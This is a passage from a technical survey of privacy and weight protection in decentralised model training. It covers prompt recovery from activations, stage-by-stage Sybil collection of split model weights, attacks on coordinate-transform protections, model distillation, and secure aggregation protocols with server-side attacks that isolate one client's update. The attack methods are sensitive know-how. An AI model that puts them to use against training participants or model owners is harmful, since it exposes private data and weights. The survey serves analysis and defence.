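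If the model's weights are public, the host hardly needs to train an attack model to recover a prompt. In any decoder, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The host can therefore run every possible first token through the earlier layers, keep the one whose activation best matches the one it received, then repeat this for each later token. A prompt of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 would take at most 25.6 million trials. If the host is one sixth of the way into a model of eight billion parameters, those trials require about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which would take a data-centre chip a few minutes. Small rounding differences between machines would make the match inexact, but the right token should normally still be the closest.

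A host cannot run that search when the weights are private, because it cannot compute the earlier layers itself. But it can send its own prompts as a customer, record the activations that reach its stage, and train an attack model on the resulting pairs of text and activations, as Dai and colleagues did. Splitting a private model among hosts can therefore protect the weights much better than it protects the prompts.

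## Keeping any participant from collecting the full weights

Splitting a private model among hosts protects its weights only if no host can collect the other pieces. Data parallelism cannot offer this protection, because each host needs every layer to compute a gradient. In pipeline parallelism, a host can run its own stage without seeing the weights of the others.

The motive for keeping the full weights from any participant is mainly financial. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2025) argues that volunteers will not pay to train a very large model unless they get a share of what it later earns. Anyone with a full copy could run the model elsewhere and keep the earnings. All eight researchers work at Pluralis Research, the company that ran Pluralis-8B, so they have a stake in showing that the problem is solvable.

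### Collecting a model one stage at a time

An attacker can collect the full weights one stage at a time. They join, copy the stage they receive, leave, and return under a new name until they have copied every stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack.

In Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, an attacker could have collected every stage open to outsiders with little effort by joining repeatedly. A machine joins without any weights. According to Pluralis Research's *startup sequence*, it then receives a link to a stored snapshot of its assigned stage and downloads the weights before doing any work. An attacker could leave as soon as the download finished. Pluralis-8B had five stages open to outsiders, and the operator kept them about equally full. If each admission gave the attacker one of the five at random, they would need an average of 11.4 admissions to see them all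 (5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)). Successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours. At that pace, a single machine would finish in under three days of a 40-day run.

A client that rejoined would not have looked unusual either. Avraham and colleagues counted 208 admitted clients by IP address, and 106 of them joined again later.

This attacker would have 20 of the model's 32 layers, but would still lack the first and last stages, which Pluralis kept on its own machines. They could hold the 20 layers fixed and train the missing 12, an option that Long and colleagues mention without measuring the compute it would take. The pieces would also come from different moments in training, which matters less late in a run, when the weights change slowly, and not at all once training has finished.

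To estimate the attacker's chances in general, suppose they control a share *p* of the available machines, each of *S* stages runs on *R* machines at once, and the organiser reassigns machines at random at each of *T* time steps. The chance of missing a given stage throughout is (1 − *p*)<sup>*RT*</sup>, so the chance of seeing every stage is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^{S} \approx (pRT)^{S}$$

The approximation on the right holds only while *pRT* is small. Long and colleagues conclude that even a small attacker can succeed once *T* reaches about 1/(*pR*), which is a little early. With *p* = 1% and *R* = 5, that is 20 steps. By then the attacker has a 63% chance of having seen any particular stage, but only a 4% chance of having seen all seven. After 200 steps the chance is 99.97%. (The approximation gives ten million at that point.)

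### The excludability ratio

Long and colleagues measure protection by comparing the cost of getting a copy with the cost of training the original:

$$\mathcal{E}_r = \frac{C(M')}{C(\hat{M})}$$

Here M̂ is the original model, M′ is a copy that performs about equally well on a chosen test, and *C* is computing effort, including what the attacker spends on taking part. This is the excludability ratio. A ratio near 0 means that copying takes very little effort compared with training, and a ratio of 1 means that it takes as much effort as training a new model. The definition assumes the best possible attack, but researchers can measure only the attacks they have thought of, so any measured ratio is an upper limit on the true one.

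Long and colleagues think that a ratio above 0.1 would very likely keep a model out of an attacker's reach, but this depends on the model's size. At Cruz's price for B200 chips, and assuming they run at 40% of peak speed, a tenth of the compute used to train Pluralis-8B costs about $6,000, while a tenth of that used for Grok 4 would cost about $100 million.

### Changing the coordinates between stages

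Long and colleagues propose repeatedly changing the coordinates in which neighbouring stages exchange activations, so that pieces of the model collected at different times don't fit together. They call a model protected this way an Unextractable Protocol Model.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix *V*, and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix *U*. If *h* is the list of numbers for one token, written as a row, the two steps give *hVU*. Any invertible matrix *T* multiplied by its inverse has no effect, so inserting the pair between the stages changes nothing:

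$$hVU = hV\,(T\,T^{-1})\,U = h\,(VT)\,(T^{-1}U)$$

A machine in the first stage draws a random *T*, computes its inverse and sends both to the next stage. The first stage replaces *V* with *VT*, and the second replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. Both then delete *T* and its inverse. After perhaps 30 seconds, they repeat the procedure, applying a new random matrix to the already transformed weights.

A small example shows the effect. Take *h* = (1, 2) and

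$$V_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first stage sends *hV*<sub>0</sub> = (2, 3), and the second turns this into (11, 3). Now apply a first transform:

$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad V_1=V_0T_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad U_1=T_1^{-1}U_0=\begin{pmatrix}-3&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first stage now sends (−3, 2), but the second still turns it into (11, 3). A second transform, which is its own inverse, gives

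$$T_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad V_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad U_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The activations become (2, −3), and the output is (11, 3) once more.

An attacker who copied *V*<sub>0</sub> at the start and *U*<sub>2</sub> at the end would get (−7, −3) instead. To make the pieces fit, they need the product of the transforms in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix:

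$$T_1T_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A participant in the second change sees *T*<sub>2</sub> but not *T*<sub>1</sub>. If only one change separated the two pieces, the attacker would know the whole bridge, so newcomers have to wait two steps before taking part. Anyone might guess a matrix as simple as this one, but for a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token, the bridge has about four million entries.

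Transformers need one more adjustment because each layer adds its input back to its output through a shortcut, and after a transform the two no longer share the same coordinates. Long and colleagues therefore put an extra matrix on the shortcut to convert one set of coordinates into the other. This matrix depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage. They call a stage with such a matrix "fully incompatible", and a stage in which every matrix depends on only one boundary "partially incompatible".

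### The chance of catching pieces that fit

With full incompatibility, according to Long and colleagues, an attacker has to catch every stage within three consecutive steps. A participant knows the transforms applied while it is present and can shift its piece by one step, but no further. The chance of success over *T* steps is then

$$1-\left(1-\left[1-(1-p)^{3R}\right]^{S}\right)^{T-2} \approx (T-2)\,(3pR)^{S}$$

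With partial incompatibility, the attacker only has to catch each pair of neighbouring stages within three steps, and can catch different pairs at different times. The approximate chance is much higher:

$$\left[(T-2)\,(3pR)^{2}\right]^{S-1}$$

The table uses the exact formulas for no transforms and for full incompatibility. It assumes that the attacker has 1% of the machines and that each step takes 30 seconds. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers split into seven stages. A model with 32 layers could have at most about 32 stages.

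| | 7 stages, 5 copies each | 7 stages, 16 copies each | 32 stages, 5 copies each | 32 stages, 16 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transforms, 100 minutes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Transforms, 40 days | 11% | almost certain | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Transforms, one year | 67% | almost certain | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

By these formulas, the transforms protect a model very well if it has many stages but rather poorly if it has seven. Extra copies of each stage keep a run going when machines drop out, but they also give the attacker more positions to occupy. With seven stages and sixteen copies of each, about what the middle stages of Pluralis-8B had, the attacker would expect to succeed in about seven hours. Splitting the model into more stages would improve protection, but each extra stage adds network delay to every pass through the model.

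The approximation for full incompatibility fails in the seven-stage case. With five copies, it gives an impossible one-year probability of 1.8. Long and colleagues suggest that the risk stays small even over very long periods if 3*pR* is below about 0.2. Here 3*pR* is 0.15, yet the attacker has a 67% chance of success within a year. For a very small attacker, even the exact formula overstates the risk, because it treats every place in the pipeline as a separate draw. Two machines can collect at most six stages in three steps, so they could never collect all seven.

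A more serious problem is that the derivation does not account for what an attacker learns by seeing the same stage twice. In the small example, *U*<sub>0</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the same stage's weights at different times, and *U*<sub>0</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>⁻¹ is exactly the bridge matrix. The same calculation works on a full-sized model whose underlying weights are fixed, as they are after deployment. During training it should work approximately, provided the weights change little between the two observations.

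So the attacker can catch stages 1 and 2 together on one occasion and stages 2 and 3 on another, then use their two copies of stage 2 to work out the bridge, without needing every stage within three steps. Under this easier condition, partial incompatibility, and with five copies of each stage, the attacker has an 89% chance of success against seven stages after 100 minutes, and about 99% against 32 stages after 200 minutes. These times are too short, because real organisers would not reshuffle their machines every 30 seconds, but most of the benefit of having many stages still disappears.

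A patient attacker has a simpler method, which is to save the transforms. Every machine in a stage must apply the transforms at both of the stage's boundaries, and nothing forces it to delete them afterwards. In a seven-stage run, three machines that stay in stages 2, 4 and 6 see every transform at all six boundaries, and a fourth machine can take as long as it needs to collect the remaining stages. Long and colleagues recommend that machines keep the stage they first receive, which slows down an attacker who moves between stages but helps one who stays in place. A secure enclave could enforce the deletion, but it could also hide the weights directly.

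### What the tests found

Long and colleagues first checked that the transforms don't change a trained model's behaviour. They applied 10,000 successive transforms to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, changed by less than 0.01 when numbers were stored in 32 bits. In 16 bits, rounding errors accumulated until the models were unusable. They solved this by keeping a high-precision copy on disk, transforming that copy, and making a new 16-bit version from it each time. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days of service. By their error analysis, rounding errors in the high-precision copy grow only in proportion to the number of transforms, so a year should also be manageable.

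The overhead was low. For Llama 3.2 1B, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to graphics memory. A single transform reportedly takes 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2% of the interval, so the 3% presumably counts a transform in each of the model's 16 layers.

The transforms also barely changed the final training loss when they were orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. On GPT-2 at three sizes, the final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17 with transforms, and 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without. The transforms added 1.6% to training time. Matrices that also stretched the activations slightly were less reliable, and one such setting raised the smallest model's loss from 3.28 to 3.66.

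The most important test concerned an attacker who has collected every piece but at the wrong times. Long and colleagues treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage, made all the boundaries inconsistent and joined the pieces. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, no better than one with random weights. They then trained it on web text and found that the old weights gave the attacker a small advantage. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a new model to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

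That 60% probably overstates the protection of a run like Pluralis-8B. Its stages contained four or six layers each, so an attacker would have only six bad boundaries to repair, with intact groups of layers between them. Long and colleagues note that models with few bad boundaries recovered best at a learning rate typical of fine-tuning, whereas models with many needed one closer to training from scratch. This suggests that models with few bad boundaries are easier to repair, but they do not report how much compute that takes. They also do not report the obvious attack that needs less compute, which is to freeze all the collected weights and train only the missing bridge matrices. For a model of this size, those matrices would contain about 63 million numbers, compared with more than a billion in the whole model.

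These experiments all ran on single machines, with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, and they did not test attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of the hardware. They also warn that nobody could inspect or switch off a model protected this way.

### Can an attacker match the activations?

Participants see activations as well as weights, and these can give the bridge away. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, the activations at a boundary satisfy

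$$X(t') = X(t)\,\hat{T}$$

where *X* has one row for each token and T̂ is the bridge matrix. With as many independent rows as there are numbers per token, the attacker can solve for T̂ exactly. Long and colleagues accept that this would bring the excludability ratio close to zero. But they consider it impractical, because the system sends random data down random routes and the same input is very unlikely to reach the attacker twice. An attacker who also controlled an earlier stage could send the same made-up activations on both occasions, and they expect that checks for unusual activations would catch this.

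The argument is reasonable for training, where the attacker does not choose the data and the weights keep changing. It fails for a model that serves the public, because an attacker can become a customer, send the same prompts on two occasions and wait for them to reach the attacker's own machines. For Llama 3.2 1B, two prompts of 1,024 tokens would supply the 2,048 rows needed, if the rows are independent. With five copies of each stage, a prompt would reach the attacker's machine about once in five tries. Checks for unusual activations would not detect this, because the activations are genuine.

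An attacker may not need identical inputs. An orthogonal transform changes the orientation of a cloud of activations but not its shape, so an attacker with many recorded activations from both times could try to align the two clouds by the directions in which they spread most. This might not be accurate enough in thousands of dimensions, and Long and colleagues do not test it.

The checks are still only planned. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora lists defence against hostile participants as "not yet implemented". Anyone running the checks would also have to see activations, from which a curious party can recover users' text.

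### What Pluralis-8B actually protected

Pluralis-8B does not appear to have used the transforms. Avraham and colleagues mention them only as an extension of their approach. Their optimiser, AdamW, also rules out the published version of the transforms. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and squaring removes the sign needed to convert that average to the new coordinates. Long and colleagues used Muon instead for this reason.

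The run's compression would have been another obstacle. To save bandwidth, Pluralis-8B sent about 51 numbers per token between stages instead of 5,120, using a fixed scheme shared by all stages. A random transform of all 5,120 would break that scheme. Transforming only the 51 might work, but an attacker would then need only 51 independent tokens to solve for the bridge.

As the operator, Pluralis could assemble the whole model. Its machines saved snapshots to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every eight hours, and newcomers to the middle stages downloaded their weights and optimiser state from there. Anyone who broke into that storage could have taken all five middle stages without joining the run under false names.

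Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* claims only that no one contributor holds the complete weights, which was true of the outsiders in Pluralis-8B. The company's much more ambitious aim, set out in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, is that obtaining the weights should take more computing power than training the model, which means an excludability ratio above 1. Even the best results in Long and colleagues' repair tests fall short of that for orthogonal transforms, the kind that worked best in training.

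In Pluralis-13B, a newer run in September 2026, machines passed activations directly to one another instead of through central trainer processes, so those processes no longer received the activations at every boundary. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* describes this run and lists the research behind the system, but it does not include the transforms.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even when the weights are hidden, a customer can copy what a model does by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. The transforms do not make this harder, because they leave every answer unchanged.

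Long and colleagues trace the idea of copying a model by querying it to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied models through commercial prediction services. In 2020, Krishna and colleagues did the same with language models, and Wallace and colleagues copied translation systems by training on their output. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues went further and recovered the actual weights of the last layer of commercial language models with a limited number of queries.

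That last attack uses the same kind of algebra as gradient inversion. A model's final layer turns a few thousand numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the lists of scores all lie in a subspace with only a few thousand dimensions. An attacker who obtains enough lists can find this subspace, which gives them the final layer up to an unknown invertible matrix. The transforms create the same uncertainty on purpose, but here it offers little protection, because the attacker can choose any matrix that fits and train the rest of a new model around it.

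Recent work on protecting models assumes that some copying will continue. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet architecture, covers only information that a provider wants to restrict more tightly than ordinary answers. It does not claim to prevent all distillation, since anyone who may lawfully collect a model's answers can still train a model on them.

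Serving a model on strangers' machines makes that restricted information harder to protect. The host of the last stage computes scores for every possible next token, not just the one the customer receives. Those scores are better training material than the token alone, because they also show how likely the other tokens were. The host gets them for every prompt that passes through its machine, without paying for queries. Long and colleagues did not measure what distillation would cost such a host. If it costs less than 60% of training from scratch, the excludability ratio is below 0.6 even when nobody can collect a matching pair of stages.

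## Secure aggregation: adding up updates without seeing them

Splitting a model into stages can keep its weights from contributors. In federated learning, every client holds the weights, and the aim is instead to hide each client's data. Gradient inversion works best on a single client's update, but the server needs only the average of all the updates. Secure aggregation lets the server compute their sum without seeing any individual update. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published the first practical protocol in 2017, and many researchers have since tried to make it more efficient.

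### Masks that cancel

In the 2017 protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it from its own. When the server adds up everything it receives, the masks cancel.

Suppose three clients hold 5, 8 and 2. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and negative numbers wrap round (−15 becomes 85). Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 share 61, and clients 2 and 3 share 14. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

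| Client | Value | Calculation | The server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 37 + 61 = 103 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 − 37 + 14 = −15 | 85 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 − 61 − 14 = −73 | 27 |

The server adds 3, 85 and 27 to get 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the same as 5 + 8 + 2. The server learns nothing from client 1's 3 alone, because with random masks every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely. Even if client 2 reveals its masks to the server, the mask of 61 still hides client 1's value. If clients 2 and 3 both help the server, client 1 has no protection. No protocol could change that, because the two could subtract their own values from the sum.

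A real update has thousands to billions of entries. Clients round them to whole numbers and use a much larger modulus, typically 2³² or more. Each mask has to be as long as the update, so clients avoid sending masks to each other. Instead, each pair derives a short shared secret from public keys, which the server passes on, and each client expands the secret into the same long string of random-looking numbers. A server that swapped in its own public keys could learn the masks. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) point out in *Willow* that protocols of this kind therefore need either a server that distributes keys honestly or a trusted directory of every client's key.

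### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connections. If client 3 disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server gets 3 + 85 = 88 instead of 13, the sum of the two remaining values. The extra 75 is the sum of client 3's two uncancelled masks, 61 and 14.

The repair uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. For example, someone can share the number 61 among three holders, any two of whom can recover it, by picking a random slope, say 30, and taking the line 61 + 30*x* modulo 101 (the modulus must be prime). The line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 91, 20 and 50, and each holder gets one. Any two points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the secret. A single point fits every possible secret equally well. A curve of higher degree requires more holders to recover the secret.

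Before sending its masked value, each client shares the key behind its masks among the other clients in this way. When client 3 disappears, clients 1 and 2 send the server their pieces of client 3's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 61 and 14, and subtracts their sum, 75, from 88 to get 13.

But client 3 may only have been slow. If its 27 arrives after the repair, the server can add the 75 back and recover the client's update, 2. Each client therefore adds a second mask, called a self-mask, and shares the key to that mask as well. The server requests the self-masks of clients that reported and the pairwise masks of clients that didn't, and honest clients never release both for the same client. With a self-mask of 40, client 3's late message would be 67. Removing the pairwise masks would leave 42, and the server couldn't recover the 2 without the self-mask.

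A malicious server could tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and so collect both masks. Clients can prevent this by signing a list of who is online, but that takes extra messages. In *OPA*, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) count eight rounds of communication for the 2017 protocol and ten with the signatures. In every round, clients have to wait for one another. Bell-Clark and colleagues give the example of phones that check in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then the first ones may have dropped out.

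The work also grows quickly with the number of clients. A thousand clients form about 500,000 pairs. If 100 clients drop out, the server may have to recompute 90,000 masks, each as long as the model. A 2020 version, SecAgg+, pairs each client with only a small random group of others, which removes most of this work but not the waiting.

### One message per client

A client cannot compute pairwise masks until it knows who else is taking part. Several newer protocols avoid this by letting each client choose its own mask. A small committee, usually of other clients, then helps the server remove the sum of the masks.

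In OPA, from two researchers at JPMorgan, each client expands a short key into a long mask. The expansion preserves addition, so the masks of several keys add up to the mask of the summed keys. In a toy version, the mask is seven times the key, modulo 100. The keys 4, 9 and 3 give the masks 28, 63 and 21. Clients holding 5, 8 and 2 add these masks and send 33, 71 and 23, which sum to 127, or 27 modulo 100. The keys sum to 16, whose mask is 112, or 12 modulo 100. The server subtracts 12 from 27 and gets 15, the sum of the clients' values.

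The server must learn that the keys add up to 16 without learning any of them. Each client splits its key into shares, encrypts one for each of its committee members, and sends them through the server along with its masked update. Each member adds up the shares it receives and returns only the total. Adding shares gives a share of the sum, so the server can rebuild 16 but not 4, 9 or 3. If a client disappears before sending its message, no recovery step is needed.

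Anyone could undo a multiplication by seven, so OPA's practical version multiplies a key of about 2,000 numbers by a huge public matrix and rounds the result, which makes the key extremely hard to recover. Because of the rounding, the masks don't add up exactly, so clients have to leave room for error in their numbers. The protocol works only if fewer than a third of the committee members drop out or collude.

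Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured 0.31 seconds of server computation for 1,000 clients. In their protocol, each client sends 2.36 MB for an update of 50,000 numbers, about 12 times the update's unprotected size at 32 bits per number. Willow, a protocol from Google, uses much less bandwidth. For an update of 100,000 numbers, each client sends less than 500 KB, compared with 400 KB unprotected. The server needs 0.4 seconds of processor time per client, or about seven minutes for 1,000 clients.

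Willow's committee does the same amount of work however long the updates are. It also checks that the server, which may be malicious, has counted each client at most once. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce the work this check takes in *WillowFold*. Ordinary clients don't have to wait in Willow, but Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou object that its committee members have to take part in several rounds and keep secrets between rounds, whereas OPA's committee members send one message and can then leave.

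In *DISAGG*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) use no masks. Each client instead splits its update into shares for the committee, whose members add them up and return the totals. The researchers compared DisAgg with OPA for 100,000 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers. They timed the computation on one machine and estimated transfer times from typical 5G speeds.

| Seconds per training round | OPA | DisAgg |
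|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Client, sending and receiving | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Client, computing | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Committee, sending and receiving | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Committee, computing | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server, computing | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

DisAgg is faster mainly because it moves work from the server to the committee members, which are phones. With a million clients and a million parameters, the fastest setting would make each member download 12 GB per round, compared with 32 MB in OPA. Downloading 12 GB would take ten minutes at the assumed speed. A larger committee reduces the download to 269 MB per member and still leaves DisAgg three times as fast as OPA. In a test with 100 clients, a tenth of them on slow 3G connections, DisAgg was slower than OPA unless it left out the slow clients, which reduced the model's accuracy by about 1.5%.

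*NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) removes the encrypted shares that OPA's server passes on. A client and a committee member agree on a key from which both can generate the same random number. The client subtracts this number from the member's share and sends the server the difference, so the member never has to receive anything secret. With 100 clients, this reduced the committee's traffic nearly a hundredfold. However, NFSA assumes that everyone follows the protocol, while OPA includes checks against cheating.

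All these tests use models that are small by the standards of language modelling. Mehmood and colleagues left OPA out of one comparison at 1.1 million parameters because it needed too much memory. Storing its public matrix for a model of that size would take about 36 GB. Software could generate the matrix in pieces, but the computation would still grow in proportion to the model's size.

### What is in use

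*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of multi-round secure aggregation at scale, but that the need for phones to stay online has limited its use. Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* describes how the company used secure aggregation and added noise to train models for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select.

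In May 2026 Google announced a one-message protocol with client committees, much like Willow. It runs inside a secure enclave, but individual data stay encrypted even there, so a flaw in the hardware would not expose them. Google plans to use it to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content, a task that involves collecting statistics rather than training a model.

Another approach splits each value between two servers and relies on them not colluding. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes a working service that collects statistics this way. The Internet Engineering Task Force is standardising the service's protocol. The papers on OPA, DisAgg and NFSA report benchmarks but no deployments.

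Companies have also used secure aggregation among themselves. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), pharmaceutical firms train a joint model. A server adds up their updates without learning anything about the sum, which only the firms see.

### What the sum gives away

A perfect protocol still reveals the sum, and the sum depends on every client's data. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured this leakage as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the sum reduces uncertainty about one client's update. For a single round they prove the bound

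$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of clients, *B* the batch size, *C* a constant and *d\** the number of independent directions in which gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. In an experiment with small colour photographs, the estimated leakage fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch once 20 clients took part. It grew with the number of rounds.

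The bound is less reassuring for large models. If gradients vary in a million directions and 1,000 clients take part, the second term alone allows about 720 bits to leak. A 16-token passage takes fewer than 300 bits to specify, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking a whole passage, though the actual leak may be smaller. The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of hospitals.

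Mutual information is also an average, so it can hide a severe leak from one client. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, who all worked on the 2022 study, give an example with four clients in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024). Three of the clients have only zeros in the last quarter of the update, so the sum there is exactly the fourth client's contribution. This could happen in a language model if only one client's text contains a certain rare word, because the gradient for that word's input weights would come from that client alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that other clients' updates almost never provide a worst-case guarantee in practice, and that clients still need to add noise.

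*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested the worst case, in which the server knows two updates that a client might have sent and has to decide from the sum which one it was. The server simulates the training to learn what the other clients' total usually looks like, then subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder is more plausible. On census records, with a model of only 210 parameters and between 60 and 90 clients in the sum, the rates of mistaking each update for the other could both be as low as 0.5% at the same time. On images of handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters, both rates were even lower.

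Large models make this easier. For *d* parameters and *n* other clients, Ngo and colleagues estimate how far apart the two most different candidates lie, measured against the random variation in the other clients' sum:

$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

At a distance of 1, the server would still guess wrong about 31% of the time. Reaching that distance requires at least four clients per parameter, which is infeasible for a modern network.

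The title is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. The server chose between two complete updates, the most distinguishable pair among thousands of simulated ones. A real attacker usually wants to know whether one record was in the data, and seldom knows the rest of the client's batch. The result is strong evidence that summing gives no formal guarantee, but weaker evidence that a server could pick out ordinary patients. It is also compatible with the 2022 finding, because answering a yes-or-no question takes only one bit of information, far less than 5% of a batch of photographs contains.

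A more practical attack uses many rounds. Servers usually select different clients each time, and the resulting sums form a system of equations. If clients A and B add up to 12 in one round, B and C to 9 in the next, and A and C to 11 in a third, then A must be 7, B 5 and C 4. Real updates change between rounds, so the equations hold only approximately. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, therefore solve for a few features that reveal whether a given record was in the training data, rather than for the whole update. The server follows the protocol throughout, so clients cannot detect the attack. The same method can identify clients that are sabotaging the model, so the privacy leak also gives the server some ability to check on clients.

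Keeping the same clients in every round defeats this attack, because the equations then all contain the same total. The drug companies relied on this. As long as all of them took part every time, a member of the project might discover that some company had trained on a certain compound, but not which one. Full participation is feasible for a few firms with data centres but not for millions of phones.

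### Sending different models to different clients

A malicious server can isolate one client's update without using statistics, because it chooses the model on which clients compute their updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) describe such an attack in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The server sends the real model to the victim and a rigged one, which produces a gradient of zero whatever the data, to everyone else. For instance, a layer whose biases are so low that ReLU turns every output into zero passes no gradient back to the layers before it.

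In the example with three clients, suppose the server rigs the models of clients 2 and 3 so that their updates are 0 instead of 8 and 2. With the same masks, they now send 77 and 25, while client 1 still sends 3. The sum is 105, or 5 modulo 100, which is client 1's private value. The masks still cancel as intended, and adding more clients would not help if their models were rigged too. The server can then use gradient inversion on client 1's update.

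A subtler version changes very few of the model's parameters, perhaps two out of millions. In the victim's copy, the server sets them so that their gradient is nonzero only if the batch has some chosen property, such as containing a particular record. In every other client's copy, their gradient is always zero. The server can then tell from those entries of the sum whether the victim's batch has the property, while the rest of the training looks normal.

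The obvious defence is for clients to check that they all received the same model. They can compare short fingerprints of it, or use the fingerprint when they generate their pairwise masks, so that the masks fail to cancel if the models differ. Kerkouche and colleagues consider active attacks less of a practical danger than passive ones because a server that clients can catch risks its reputation. This is persuasive only where clients do check, and on phones the company that runs the server often also writes the client software that would do the checking.

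Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, identify two gaps in the comparison. Some kinds of federated learning deliberately send clients different models, for example to personalise them. A server can also send everyone the same tampered model, as in the attack on patient tables that separates records by giving many outputs different thresholds. To detect this, clients would have to inspect the model for suspicious weights, which takes little computation but is unreliable, or demand cryptographic proof that the model follows correctly from the previous round's updates, which takes a lot of computation.

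Suimon and colleagues propose revealing an entry of the sum only if enough clients contributed a nonzero value to it. Clients put an extra mask on their nonzero entries, and a committee releases the masks only for entries with enough contributors. If the server lies about how many clients contributed, it gets masks that don't match and learns nothing useful. This blocks the simple form of the zero-gradient attack, although the server and the committee see which entries each client changed. Suimon and colleagues think this poses little threat, but in a language model's input layer those positions would reveal which words a client's text contains, so the method suits images better than clinical notes. It also isn't designed to stop the server from inferring general properties of a client's data.

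None of these checks prevents leakage from an honestly computed sum. To prevent this leakage, clients have to add noise to their updates before masking them, which is a form of differential privacy.

### Why open training runs do without it

Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B hid individual updates this way. Covenant had no private data to protect, and masking would have kept its validator from screening each update. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* reports the same difficulty among companies that knew one another, where hiding the updates made it harder to measure each partner's contribution. Some protocols, including Armadillo and a variant of OPA, make clients prove that a masked update is well formed, but this doesn't show that the update improves the model.

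Masking would also undo most of Covenant's compression. At 32 bits per number, a full update for 72 billion weights takes 288 GB, and sending only the largest values reduced this to about 2 GB. Participants sent values for different positions, so pairwise masks would cancel only if everyone sent a value for every position. Even at 8 bits per number, each update would then take 72 GB, and Covenant could not have synchronised updates that large in the 70 seconds it needed.

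The protection would have been weak in any case. A round had about 17 participants and anyone with the hardware could join, so a single operator running all but one of them could subtract its own updates from the sum to recover the remaining participant's update.

In Pluralis-8B, text travelled between stages as activations, which secure aggregation does not protect. Secure aggregation could have hidden the weights that machines on the same stage sent for averaging, but only from the operator, which already had every stage's weights.

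## Differential privacy: limiting what updates and finished models reveal

Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the updates and the finished model can leak training data. Differential privacy limits how much either can reveal about one record or one person. The trainer caps the influence of each contribution and then adds enough random noise to mask it.

### What the guarantee allows

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

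$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

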